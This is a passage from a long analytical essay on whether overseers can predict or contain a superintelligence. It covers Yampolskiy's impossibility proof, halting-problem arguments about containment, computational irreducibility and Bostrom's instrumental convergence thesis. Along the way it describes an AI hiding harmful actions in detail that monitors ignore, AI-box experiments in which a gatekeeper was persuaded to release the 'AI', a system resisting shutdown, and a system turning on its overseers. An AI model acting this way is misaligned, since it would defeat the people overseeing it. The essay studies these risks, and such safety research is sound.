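Vinding thinks this ability to ask why makes the chimpanzee comparison misleading. In his view, people have symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next, while chimpanzees have neither. He calls this difference a step from zero to one and argues that it cannot happen again. A future mind might predict the movements of the planets a little more accurately than astronomers do, but it cannot repeat the step from having no physics to having some. Similarly, it can refine biology, but people have already discovered natural selection.

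He quotes two other writers who reach much the same conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson disputes the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly and already have several sciences of mind, so he expects them to understand much about minds far more capable than their own.

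The technology writer Ramez Naam points out that any future intelligence will have to obey the laws of physics. He imagines a computer built from an entire solar system and notes that people can already calculate how much computing it could do and how long its messages would take to reach another star. He also expects processes inside it to compete for resources, because its energy and matter would be limited.

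No chimpanzee can make predictions like these about people, but the predictions are mostly about what physics rules out and how large populations tend to behave. An overseer whose AI system has access to a company's bank account wants to know whether the system will move the money, which no law of physics prevents. Game theory might help, but only if the overseer knows the system's goals. Hanson himself writes about understanding the "general nature" of another mind, and economists who understand the general nature of markets still cannot predict tomorrow's share prices.

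Vinding's history of the gap also creates a difficulty for his conclusion. He stresses that science and technology developed long after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, among people who probably had about the same potential to learn as people today. This is good evidence that larger brains alone do not explain the gap, but it also means that a huge gap in understanding can open between people with the same kind of brain. Naam says that humans who lived before complex symbolic thought would have been totally incapable of understanding modern life.

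Having language would not have been enough either, as the example of the eleventh-century person and the air conditioner shows. If a superintelligence did several centuries' worth of science in a few months, its overseers might likewise be able to learn what it knew, but not before it acted. So even if Vinding is right that there is no second step from zero to one, the overseers could still be unable to predict the system.

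### Vinding's chess argument

Vinding also disputes the idea that the village idiot and Einstein are close together in intelligence. He uses chess as an example because players are rated on a common scale, Elo. He gives a beginner about 300 points, an expert 2,000 to 2,199, and Magnus Carlsen 2,882, the highest rating any human has achieved. He cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3,600. On these figures, Carlsen is about 2,580 points above the beginner but only about 720 below a perfect player.

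The difference between two ratings gives the score that the weaker player can expect, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If the stronger player is *D* points ahead, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>).

With *D* at 718, the expected score is about 1.6%, close to Vinding's figure of 1.5%. If that score came entirely from draws, Carlsen would draw about three games in a hundred against the perfect player and lose the rest. The beginner could expect to score one point in about 2.85 million games against Carlsen. Nobody has tested that prediction, but the gap between them is clearly very large.

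The estimated ceiling may be too low. In recent years, the volunteer-run Computer Chess Rating Lists have rated the program Stockfish a little above 3,600 at slower games and above 3,700 at faster ones. These programs play each other, so their ratings are not strictly comparable with human ones. Still, if 3,600 were the ceiling, existing programs would already have reached it. If the true ceiling were 4,000, Carlsen would be 1,118 points below it. That is still less than half his lead over the beginner, so Vinding's comparison would still hold.

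The history of computer chess also supports him. A program first beat a novice in the 1950s, but it took more than four decades and about a millionfold increase in computing power before one defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If the weakest and strongest humans were almost the same, programs should have gone from beating one to beating the other much sooner.

Chess may be unusual, as Vinding acknowledges. Most experts think a perfectly played game is a draw. Once two players make very few mistakes, they draw nearly all their games, and further improvement hardly changes their ratings. The gap above Carlsen may therefore be small because there is little left to gain at chess. Nobody knows whether there is more left to gain at designing weapons or persuading people, abilities that matter much more to overseers. Still, the wide human range in chess is enough to cast doubt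 on a single scale with the village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100.

But a wide range of human ability does not make a superintelligence easier to predict. The gap in chess skill between an expert and Carlsen is about as large as the gap between Carlsen and Vinding's perfect player. An expert who plays Carlsen loses almost every game and cannot reliably predict his next move. Gaps between people are therefore already large enough to prevent exact prediction, without any difference in kind. A difference in kind would matter more if it meant that overseers could not understand the system's plans even after someone explained them.

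### Could people notice that they lacked something?

Vinding says that people have already taken the important steps, but defenders of the chimpanzee comparison can reply that he can count only the steps people know about, and that people would not be able to see a further one. If chimpanzees could list the abilities that matter, they might mention strength, a good memory and knowing who is friends with whom. They would leave out language, because they do not know it exists. Even a human observer watching our ancestors six million years ago would probably not have guessed that slightly better communication would eventually take their descendants to the Moon.

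For example, someone using only ordinary digits can write any whole number, however large, but cannot write a half. A person who only ever counted sheep might think the system was complete, because they would never notice anything missing while counting.

This reply makes it hard to be certain there is no further step, but it is no evidence that there is one. A superintelligence could use the same reasoning to wonder about minds above its own, and so could those minds.

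The philosopher Daniel Dennett also pointed out that electrons do not baffle a monkey, because it cannot understand the question of what they are. People, by contrast, can ask many questions that they cannot yet answer, so they know about some of their own ignorance. This gives them an advantage over the monkey, although there may be other questions they have never thought to ask.

### Can people understand anything that can be understood?

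The physicist David Deutsch thinks no gap in understanding like the one between chimpanzees and humans could separate humans from a superintelligence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind could explain. He draws partly on the theory of computation, which holds that any general-purpose computer can do whatever another can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also follow any program one step at a time. Deutsch concludes that people can make up for a lack of speed or memory by using tools. He thinks the claim that other minds could explain things people never could is no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

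On this view, people are above a threshold that chimpanzees are below, and a superintelligence would be above the same threshold. It could think faster and remember more than people, but it could not have a kind of understanding that people are incapable of.

The difficult step in the argument is from following a program to understanding it. A child can do long division correctly without knowing why the method works. The philosopher John Searle imagined somebody who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that people can also acquire the understanding. This is plausible if understanding is a kind of computation that human brains can learn to perform, but the theory of computation does not establish that they can.

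The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in a 1989 paper. He argued that minds are products of biology, so each kind of mind should be able to form some concepts and not others. Monkeys can understand things that rats cannot, and people things that monkeys cannot. He saw no reason to expect that people could understand everything.

McGinn's main example of cognitive closure was the question of how brains produce consciousness. People know their own consciousness by introspection, which does not reveal their neurons. When they examine a brain, they find only tissue. McGinn concluded that something natural connects the brain to consciousness, and that people cannot form the concept of it.

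The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people may eventually solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. He gives the example of a rat, which can learn a complicated route through a maze. However much it practises, it cannot learn to turn at every prime-numbered junction, because it has no concept of a prime. Chomsky thinks the inborn structure that makes some subjects easy for people to learn must also put others out of reach.

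The disagreement is mainly about whether human thought is general enough to escape the limits that evolution set for other animals. Deutsch can point to quantum mechanics, which people worked out even though it was no use to their ancestors on the savannah. McGinn and Chomsky can answer that such successes do not show that people can understand everything. An experiment seems unlikely to settle this, because nobody can tell a question that humans can never answer from one that will take them another three centuries.

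Overseers do not always need to know who is right. If McGinn is right about consciousness, people have never understood how their friends' brains produce it, but they can predict that a friend kept waiting for an hour will be annoyed.

Closure would be a serious problem if a system's plans depended on a concept that no human could form. Its overseers might then be unable to say what result it was aiming at, and they would need some way to judge whether anyone would get hurt that didn't rely on understanding the plan.

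### A trillion operations by hand

Even if Deutsch is right, people may not be able to understand a system quickly enough to predict it. Imagine that an overseer wants to know what a program will do and decides to work through it with a pencil. If the program takes a trillion steps and the overseer does one every second without stopping to sleep, the calculation takes

10<sup>12</sup> seconds ÷ 31.6 million seconds a year ≈ 31,700 years.

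A modern AI chip can do a trillion operations in well under a second. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learns during training) needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce each fragment of a word, so a trillion operations produce about five fragments, or fewer than four words. An overseer doing the same calculation by hand, at one operation per second, would need more than 30,000 years to work out those words.

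If a million overseers could divide the work perfectly, each doing one operation a second, they could finish in eleven and a half days. But the model's layers run in order, so many overseers would have to wait for others to finish. They would also make mistakes, and at one error per million operations, the calculation would contain a million errors.

This would be exact-action prediction in its purest form, and nobody involved would need to understand anything about the model.

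An explanation can make a calculation much shorter. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because they do not have to follow every atom in the Moon. If a similarly short explanation of a superintelligence's behaviour existed, people might be able to use it in time. Deutsch's argument implies that people could understand such an explanation, but not that every decision has a short one or that anyone will find it soon. Fermat's Last Theorem took more than 350 years to prove, although schoolchildren could understand what it said.

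Deutsch would let people use computers for the parts that take too long. An overseer who does this no longer needs 31,700 years, but has to trust the computer's answer. If only another superintelligence can do the work in time, the overseer must judge both systems.

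## Is it provable that a lesser mind cannot predict a greater one?

People can sometimes overcome a shortage of time or concepts, but if a limit has been validly proved, more time or teaching won't remove it. Writers on AI safety have claimed to prove that people cannot predict a superintelligence. Yampolskiy's proof depends on what it means for one mind to be smarter than another. Other proofs use computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer can answer. Most of these proofs do establish something, but usually something narrower than what overseers are worried about.

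### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy assumes the opposite of what he wants to show and derives a contradiction. Line by line, the proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
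5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The first line has to mean every decision. A weak chess player can often guess a grandmaster's next move, for example when the grandmaster has to recapture a queen, and still lose every game because of the moves he can't guess. The paper's journal version is subtitled "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent", and the word "all" leaves room for good but imperfect prediction.

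The second line is true, but it matters how the person makes the predictions. Suppose an overseer runs a second copy of the system through a simulation of tomorrow's situation. If the copy behaves exactly like the original, she can predict every decision without becoming any smarter. This doesn't contradict the second line, because she and the copy together are as smart as the superintelligence. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* excludes this case by limiting the claim to people who predict "without machine aid". Using a copy also has drawbacks, because it may be as dangerous as the original and the overseer has to reproduce everything the original will see, including any random numbers it uses.

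The third line depends on whether speed is part of intelligence. In a comment on Arbital's entry, a reader points out that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and find its next move, although this would take far too long. If intelligence only means reaching the right answer eventually, that person is as intelligent as Deep Blue. If speed counts, there is no contradiction, because the person is less intelligent than Deep Blue but can still work out all its moves.

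Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, thinks speed is part of intelligence. He imagines a ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question, and expects people would consider it less intelligent. Yampolskiy's proof therefore works only for predictions that arrive before the decision. This limit is minor, because overseers have little use for predictions that come later.

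Minds of unequal intelligence can also make the same decisions when the decisions are easy. A child who knows noughts and crosses well can predict that a superintelligence will block a line of two, because the child already knows the best move. When several moves are equally good, the child may guess wrong, but being better at the game wouldn't help.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that people can check the source code of a fixed noughts-and-crosses program and fully control it. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could control simpler systems too, and because he expects advancing technology to eventually force people to face it. But even if such a superintelligence proved impossible to control, simpler systems might still be controllable.

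The proof does not apply to predictions about what a system won't do, since these need none of its skill. For example, a weak player can predict that a chess program with no arm won't knock over the board. But in a position with 30 legal moves, an onlooker who can rule out ten still has 20 to choose from, and would need to rule out 29 to know the move. Ruling out a move only because it looks stupid is also risky, since a grandmaster may give up a queen for reasons the onlooker can't see.

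### What is left of the proof

With these corrections, the proof supports the claim that in a rich domain such as chess, an unaided person cannot predict, in time, every move of an agent that plays better than they do. This claim is close to Vinge's principle.

It is nearly a theorem that a weaker player cannot always predict a stronger one in a timed, scored game. If Boris consistently scores better than Anna, there must be positions in which she would predict his move wrongly or too late, since otherwise she could copy him and score as well as he does. The argument doesn't show how many such positions there are or how much they matter, and it applies to any two human players of different strength as well as to a person and a superintelligence.

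Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. He would measure surprise by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. He gives no evidence for the rule, and there are obvious exceptions. For example, a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses would be no more surprising than a careful twelve-year-old.

### Predicting a plan of 40 steps

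Even very good predictions of single steps may not add up to a good prediction of a long plan. Suppose an overseer predicts each step with 90% accuracy, and her errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. Her chance of predicting a 40-step plan in full is

0.9<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5%. On average, she still gets 36 of the 40 steps right.

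| Accuracy at each step | Average errors in 40 steps | Chance of getting all 40 right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An overseer who understands the plan will probably get most steps right, while one who has misunderstood it may get most of them wrong. In the extreme case, an overseer predicts nine plans in ten perfectly and gets every step of the tenth wrong. Her accuracy at each step is still 90%, and her chance of predicting a whole plan is also 90%.

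Predicting 36 of 40 steps is enough if the overseer misses only the names the system gives its files, but not if one of the missed steps is a payment to a stranger.

The same arithmetic makes limit predictions harder, because a prediction that a system will never do something covers every step it takes. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing a forbidden line, again independently. A system that takes a million actions a day has a 63% chance of crossing the line on the first day. An overseer who wanted to be sure would need an argument that covers all the actions at once, such as a mathematical proof. Computability theory seems to show that such proofs are sometimes impossible.

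### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts to ten will stop. Another program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop only if it finds one. Nobody knows whether there is such a number, so nobody knows whether the program will stop. Running it may not settle the question, because a program that has been running for a year might still stop tomorrow.

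In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Deciding this is called the halting problem. To see why no such method exists, suppose there were a halting-detector that always gave a correct answer. Someone could use it to build a contrary program. When given the text of any program, the contrary program uses the detector to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs for ever, and if the answer is no, it stops.

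The customer then gives the contrary program its own text as input. The program runs forever if the detector predicts that it will stop, and stops if the detector predicts that it will run forever. The detector is wrong either way, so the company cannot have built what it claims to sell.

Mathematicians call a question undecidable when no method answers it correctly in every case. People can still answer it in many particular cases, such as whether a program that counts to ten will eventually stop.

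### From a harm-detector to a halting-detector

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply Turing's result to AI safety. They imagine a perfect harm detector that can determine in finite time, without hurting anyone, whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. A control system could then use the detector to block every harmful program and allow the rest.

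They show that this detector is impossible by describing a program called HaltHarm. It takes any other program, *T*, with an input, *I*, and does two things in order:

1. it runs *T* on *I*;
2. it harms people.

Running *T* hurts nobody, because *T* has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm harms people if *T* stops, because it then goes on to the second line, and is harmless if *T* runs for ever. A perfect harm-detector could therefore be used as a perfect halting-detector, which Turing proved cannot exist.

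To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program on inputs as complicated as the state of the world, and that it has at least one way of harming people. They conclude that no single method can contain such a machine in every case. They accept that approximate methods might make errors as rare as anyone likes, but could not eliminate them.

Alfonseca and colleagues use a puzzle about very small programs to show how hard it can be to prove whether a program will ever stop. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among programs with the same number of internal states. When they wrote, the best five-state program known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had managed to prove that about 40 other five-state programs would run for ever. The best six-state program then known ran for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup>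 steps, whereas the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that no five-state program that halts runs longer than the known champion. So people can answer some hard questions about particular programs, even without a method that works for all programs. But these programs had only five states, and a superintelligence would have many more.

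### Rice's theorem and Fox's objection

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns questions about what a program does, such as whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no method can answer the question correctly for every program.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to harm and to superintelligence itself, so they think people might not even know when a superintelligent machine had arrived. They say the theorem covers any property that some machines have and others lack. Fox points out that this is too broad. Some Turing machines, the idealised computers used to state these results, have twelve internal states and others do not, and anyone can tell which by counting. The theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on which outputs a machine gives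 for which inputs, not on how the machine works.

Speed depends on how a machine works, because a programmer can always add pointless loops that slow a program without changing its answers. Fox conjectures that intelligence and moral behaviour both require some speed. He imagines a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. If it takes too long to decide, it goes off the cliff.

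He makes a similar point about keeping secrets. A machine might write a secret on its tape, erase it and give a harmless answer. Another machine might give the same answer without writing the secret down. They have the same inputs and outputs, but only the first could reveal the secret to somebody watching the tape. So if containment includes keeping secrets while the machine is running, Rice's theorem alone does not show that containment is undecidable.

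Fox's objection does not show that containment is decidable. He proves that some properties that depend on a machine's workings are undecidable too, and he suspects that containment is one of them, partly because a machine might persuade somebody to let it out. His claims about intelligence and morality also rest on conjectures. Purely behavioural properties remain undecidable, and the HaltHarm argument does not need Rice's theorem. But his objection gives engineers a reason to specify how a system should work as well as what it should do.

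### Arbitrary programs and chosen ones

Overseers do not have to judge every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a perfectly predictable program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

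In an essay for a competition on the risks of AI, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the halting argument to calculators. For any program, a programmer could write a second one that behaves like a calculator only if the first eventually stops. So no method can determine, for every program, whether it will always behave like a calculator. Manufacturers can still make reliable calculators.

Engineers can also write programs that are easy to check. If every loop in a program has a fixed maximum number of repetitions and nothing else in it can repeat, the program is certain to stop, so a checker only has to confirm that the loops have limits. A language model's computation for each fragment of a word is certain to stop because it passes signals through a fixed number of layers. Knowing this does not show what the fragment will be or what anyone will do after reading it, so engineers would also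 need to find designs that make the more important properties easy to check.

Turing's and Rice's results rule out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right, but they allow one that can answer "I don't know" and approves a program only when it can prove that the program is safe. Such a checker would reject some harmless programs, which programmers would have to rewrite in a form it could handle.

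Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions would help with a superintelligence. Engineers use them for tasks such as scheduling trains, but people would want a superintelligence to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change. The researchers think this would require a machine that can run any program and take the whole state of the world as its input.

CSER replies that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, even if it surpasses people at all the tasks they usually face. It notes that a person with pencil and paper could follow any program, but does not pick programs at random. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident. They cite a result that language models with added memory can carry out any computation, and say that nobody has a promising way to build a highly intelligent system without that ability. CSER also warns that a system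 may be predictable in principle but too complicated to predict in practice.

A machine that can run any program may still be possible to contain. Web browsers run programs from websites their designers have never heard of. The designers try to make sure that none of these programs can read the user's files, without working out what each one will do. The HaltHarm argument depends on a similar barrier. *T* could be any program, but Alfonseca and colleagues know that it will not hurt anyone, because it has no contact with the outside world. This is a limit prediction, and they can make it without knowing anything else about *T*.

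Real barriers can fail. Browsers have security holes, and a superintelligence would be better at finding them than most website developers are. People can be a weak point too. Fox describes five experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI system confined to a text chat and somebody else played its gatekeeper. In three of them, Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out. These problems are serious, but they do not follow from the halting problem.

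A deadline also changes the question. No method can always tell whether a program will ever stop, but anyone can find out whether it stops within a billion steps by running it for that long. Similarly, whether a system will cause harm before Friday is decidable in Turing's sense if the overseer can simulate the system and its surroundings until then, though that is a very large assumption.

Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of possible states, so if it receives no new input and never stops, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, an observer could wait for this. But for a computer with one gigabyte of memory, the number of possible states has about 2.4 billion digits, so the wait could be far longer than the age of the universe. Prediction is then logically possible but may take too long to help an overseer.

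### Can a system predict itself?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the halting argument leaves room for safe AI, so they offer another argument that applies to particular intelligent systems. They assume that no intelligent agent can be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a fairly simple method could predict with certainty whether a system's decisions would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could use the method on itself and learn the result before weighing the reasons. That contradicts the assumption, so they conclude that no such method exists.

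They accept that an outsider might predict a person's choice between pasta and ratatouille from detailed knowledge of the person's brain, but they think this would take far more computing than making the choice. They also admit that their argument rules out only predicting a choice with certainty. A person can be fairly sure, without much thought, that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

The assumption is more convincing for choices than for limits. A committee with £1,000 and no credit can be certain before it meets that it will not spend £5,000, even if it has no idea what it will buy. A system might similarly know some of its own limits and still have much to decide. The argument is stronger if the system could remove the limit by deciding to, because its safety would then depend on its deliberation.

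### Computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy also cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out where it will be after a million steps is to work through all of them. Eclipses are not like this, because astronomers can predict them without working through every step in between.

Wolfram studied the idea with cellular automata. The simplest are rows of black and white cells that all update together, step by step. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule gives the middle cell's next colour for each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules.

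In one cellular automaton, every cell copies its left-hand neighbour at each step, so anyone can predict that after a million steps the pattern will have moved a million cells to the right. Another, Rule 110, produces patterns so complicated that a row of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, and nobody knows a similar shortcut for predicting them.

Irreducibility does not make prediction impossible, because a faster computer can run the same process and finish first. But overseers may not have a computer faster than the superintelligence. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* says irreducibility could mean that physicists would have to stop looking for models they can solve, and instead build computational models and observe how those models behave.

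Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether ignoring some of the detail makes an irreducible process predictable. They replaced each block of neighbouring cells with a single new cell, then looked for a rule that would predict the new cells correctly. In the check that *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes, simplifying the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original process and simplifying at the end.

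Israeli and Goldenfeld found rules that simplified automata of every type in Wolfram's classification, from the simplest to the most complex, by leaving out small-scale detail. At least one of these automata, Rule 110, is irreducible and can work as a general-purpose computer. The rules turned it into a much simpler system whose behaviour people could predict exactly, though without the small-scale detail of the original.

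An irreducible process may still have no useful simplified version, because simplifying it may discard the detail somebody needs. An overseer would want a version that tracked whether money had left an account or anyone had been hurt. Nobody has shown whether a superintelligence's behaviour could be simplified in this way. Unlike cellular automata, which have no goals, a superintelligence might hide a harmful action among the details its overseers had chosen to ignore.

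### The limits apply to machines too

The results of Turing and Rice apply to machines and people, however intelligent they are. Fox argues that any intelligent machine must obey the laws of physics, and that, as far as physicists know, no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. A superintelligence could answer many questions much sooner than people can, but it could not build a perfect halting detector either.

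Irreducibility also limits every predictor. If a process has no shortcut, even a superintelligence has to go through every step, although it may do so faster.

Vinge's principle depends on a difference in ability, but neither mind has to be human. As Arbital explains, an AI system that designs a more capable successor is in the same position, and has to approve the design by reasoning about all the possibilities together. For example, it might try to prove that the successor will never disable its own off switch, whatever it sees and however it responds.

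The theorems would also hold if the overseers were machines ten thousand times faster than people, so they are not evidence that human brains are too small or too slow to predict a superintelligence's behaviour.

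## What can be predicted of an agent whose moves cannot be?

A weaker chess player cannot predict every move of a stronger one, but she may still predict who will win. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and makes some moves too subtle for the world's best players to understand. The writer would still bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won one.

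Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of the moves in a game but more sure of who will win. This sounds like a contradiction, because the moves determine the result.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose Anna is playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves she writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20, as there are at the start of a game, and she has no idea which is best, she can give each 5%. These forecasts are vague but accurate, since Deep Blue will play exactly one in 20 of the moves she gives a 5% chance.

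Anna could instead play RandomBlue, a hypothetical program that picks each move at random, using the probabilities she assigns to Deep Blue's moves. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents in every position. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue, which will soon leave its queen where she can take it.

The difference matters most when her opponent does something odd. Suppose it moves its queen next to one of her pawns, which she had thought very unlikely. If her opponent is RandomBlue, the lottery has probably picked a bad move, and she can take the queen. If it is Deep Blue, she has probably missed something and should look for a trap, because Deep Blue calculated that every alternative was worse.

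Probability theory seems to rule this out. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

P(game) = P(move 1) × P(move 2, given move 1) × P(move 3, given moves 1 and 2) × …

If Anna assigns the same probabilities to both opponents' moves and would reply to them in the same way, each possible game is as likely against one as against the other, so her chance of winning should be the same. She can expect different results only because she never does the whole calculation. With 20 choices each time, an opponent can make its first 40 moves in 20<sup>40</sup>, or about 10<sup>52</sup>, ways, even before counting her replies. If she could work through them all, she would know which moves were good and would no longer give each of Deep Blue's moves a 5% probability.

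Suppose a locked box has two buttons. The left one opens it if the trillionth binary digit of pi is 0, and the right one opens it if the digit is 1. A machine that has calculated the digit will open the box, while somebody who tosses a coin will open it half the time. An onlooker who doesn't know the digit gives each button a 50% chance of being pressed in both cases, but can still be sure that the machine will succeed. With ten boxes that use ten different digits, the machine will open them all, while the coin-tosser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing the same. An onlooker who could calculate pi instantly could also predict which buttons the machine would press.

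Yudkowsky and Soares explain the chess case similarly in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their book. The rules of chess determine which positions are winning, but no player can see all the consequences of those rules. A stronger player sees more of them, so when a move from Stockfish surprises a weaker player, it is evidence that the weaker player missed a consequence.

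### The intentional stance

Anna expects Deep Blue to win because she believes it is trying to win and is good at chess. Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. The observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what goals and beliefs it probably has, and expects it to do whatever would best achieve those goals if the beliefs were true.

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting. In the physical stance, people use the laws of physics, for example to predict where a dropped phone will land. In the design stance, they rely on what something is for, so they expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. Dennett argued in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complicated for even their designers to predict by either method, and that the most practical approach was to treat them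 as opponents who wanted to win. This approach requires only that a chess computer behave as if it had a goal, not that it have feelings.

An observer using the intentional stance can predict an agent's exact move only when the observer can see what a rational agent would do, as when Deep Blue has just one legal move that avoids checkmate.

People can also attribute the wrong goals to an agent. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) repeats Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that a giant insect would find the same things attractive as a man does.

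### Bostrom's three grounds for prediction

Bostrom thinks a machine's goals could be much stranger than an insect's. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. But he thinks people could still predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour, and he suggests three ways to do so.

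One way to predict what a superintelligence will do is to rely on its designers' competence. If they can give a system a lasting goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal, even before it exists. But it is hard to know whether the designers have succeeded. Companies train today's AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing goals into them directly, so a company's intentions are only indirect evidence of what its system will pursue.

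An agent's motives may also be predictable if it inherits them from a human. If engineers copied a person's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, the copy might keep that person's motives even after being made far more intelligent. Bostrom warns that the copying or the later improvements could corrupt those motives. Language models learn from human writing but are not copies of anyone's brain, so their human source is much weaker evidence about what they will do.

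The last approach is to look for things that would help with almost any goal. Somebody going abroad will want a passport, whether the trip is to Peru or Japan. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same intermediate goals. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping their present final goals, thinking better, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Even a system whose only goal was to count sand would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not count sand while off.

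The same reasoning can help people understand an unfamiliar machine. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, even if they didn't know what the power was for.

Bostrom thinks this kind of prediction becomes more useful as an agent becomes more intelligent, because the agent is more likely to notice what would help it. But he doesn't think the five goals always apply. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be very clever itself. Similarly, a young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent might also change its own goals to make a promise believable. Even if people correctly predict that a superintelligence will seek resources, they may not be able to predict how it will get them.

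He also warns overseers not to rely on good behaviour that merely happens to be useful to a system. Suppose a system wants only to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people because they supply its electricity. If it later finds it could calculate more digits without them, it may turn on them at once. An overseer who relied on its record of cooperation would make the same mistake as Russell's chicken.

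### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the convergence thesis with decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assumes for the sake of argument that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks which choices she would be more likely to make.

He first distinguishes what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him get much of what he wants, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he doesn't think the money is worth the time it would take to earn. Similarly, if Sia wanted only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, she would have no reason to stop on the way and develop advanced technology.

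In Gallow's model, every possible outcome *W* has a number *D*(*W*), which measures how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The value of an act *A* is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if she does *A*:

value of *A* = Σ *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*) × *D*(*W*).

He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy Sia, and that knowing how much she likes one outcome gives no information about how much she likes the others. So when she compares any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. If she could seize a power station or leave it alone, there would be a 50% chance that she would prefer to seize it.

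When there are three or more acts, though, she is more likely to choose some than others. Acts with predictable results have an advantage. An act that could lead to many different outcomes usually has a middling value, because the good and bad ones average out, so an act with one certain outcome is more likely to be her favourite, and also more likely to be her least favourite.

Sia also tends to keep her options open. Suppose somebody offers her one of five prizes each day, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 20% chance that she likes the first one best, and so an 80% chance that she will wait.

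A similar argument gives her a reason to preserve her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will certainly make her take the first prize. She can reach two outcomes by keeping her desires but only one by changing them. If she is equally likely to prefer each of these three outcomes, the probability that she keeps her desires is two-thirds.

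Gallow accepts that the last result supports one of Bostrom's claims. But he finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence, and concludes that the thesis is "mostly false". He illustrates the difference between keeping options open and trying to survive with a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, in his model she is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

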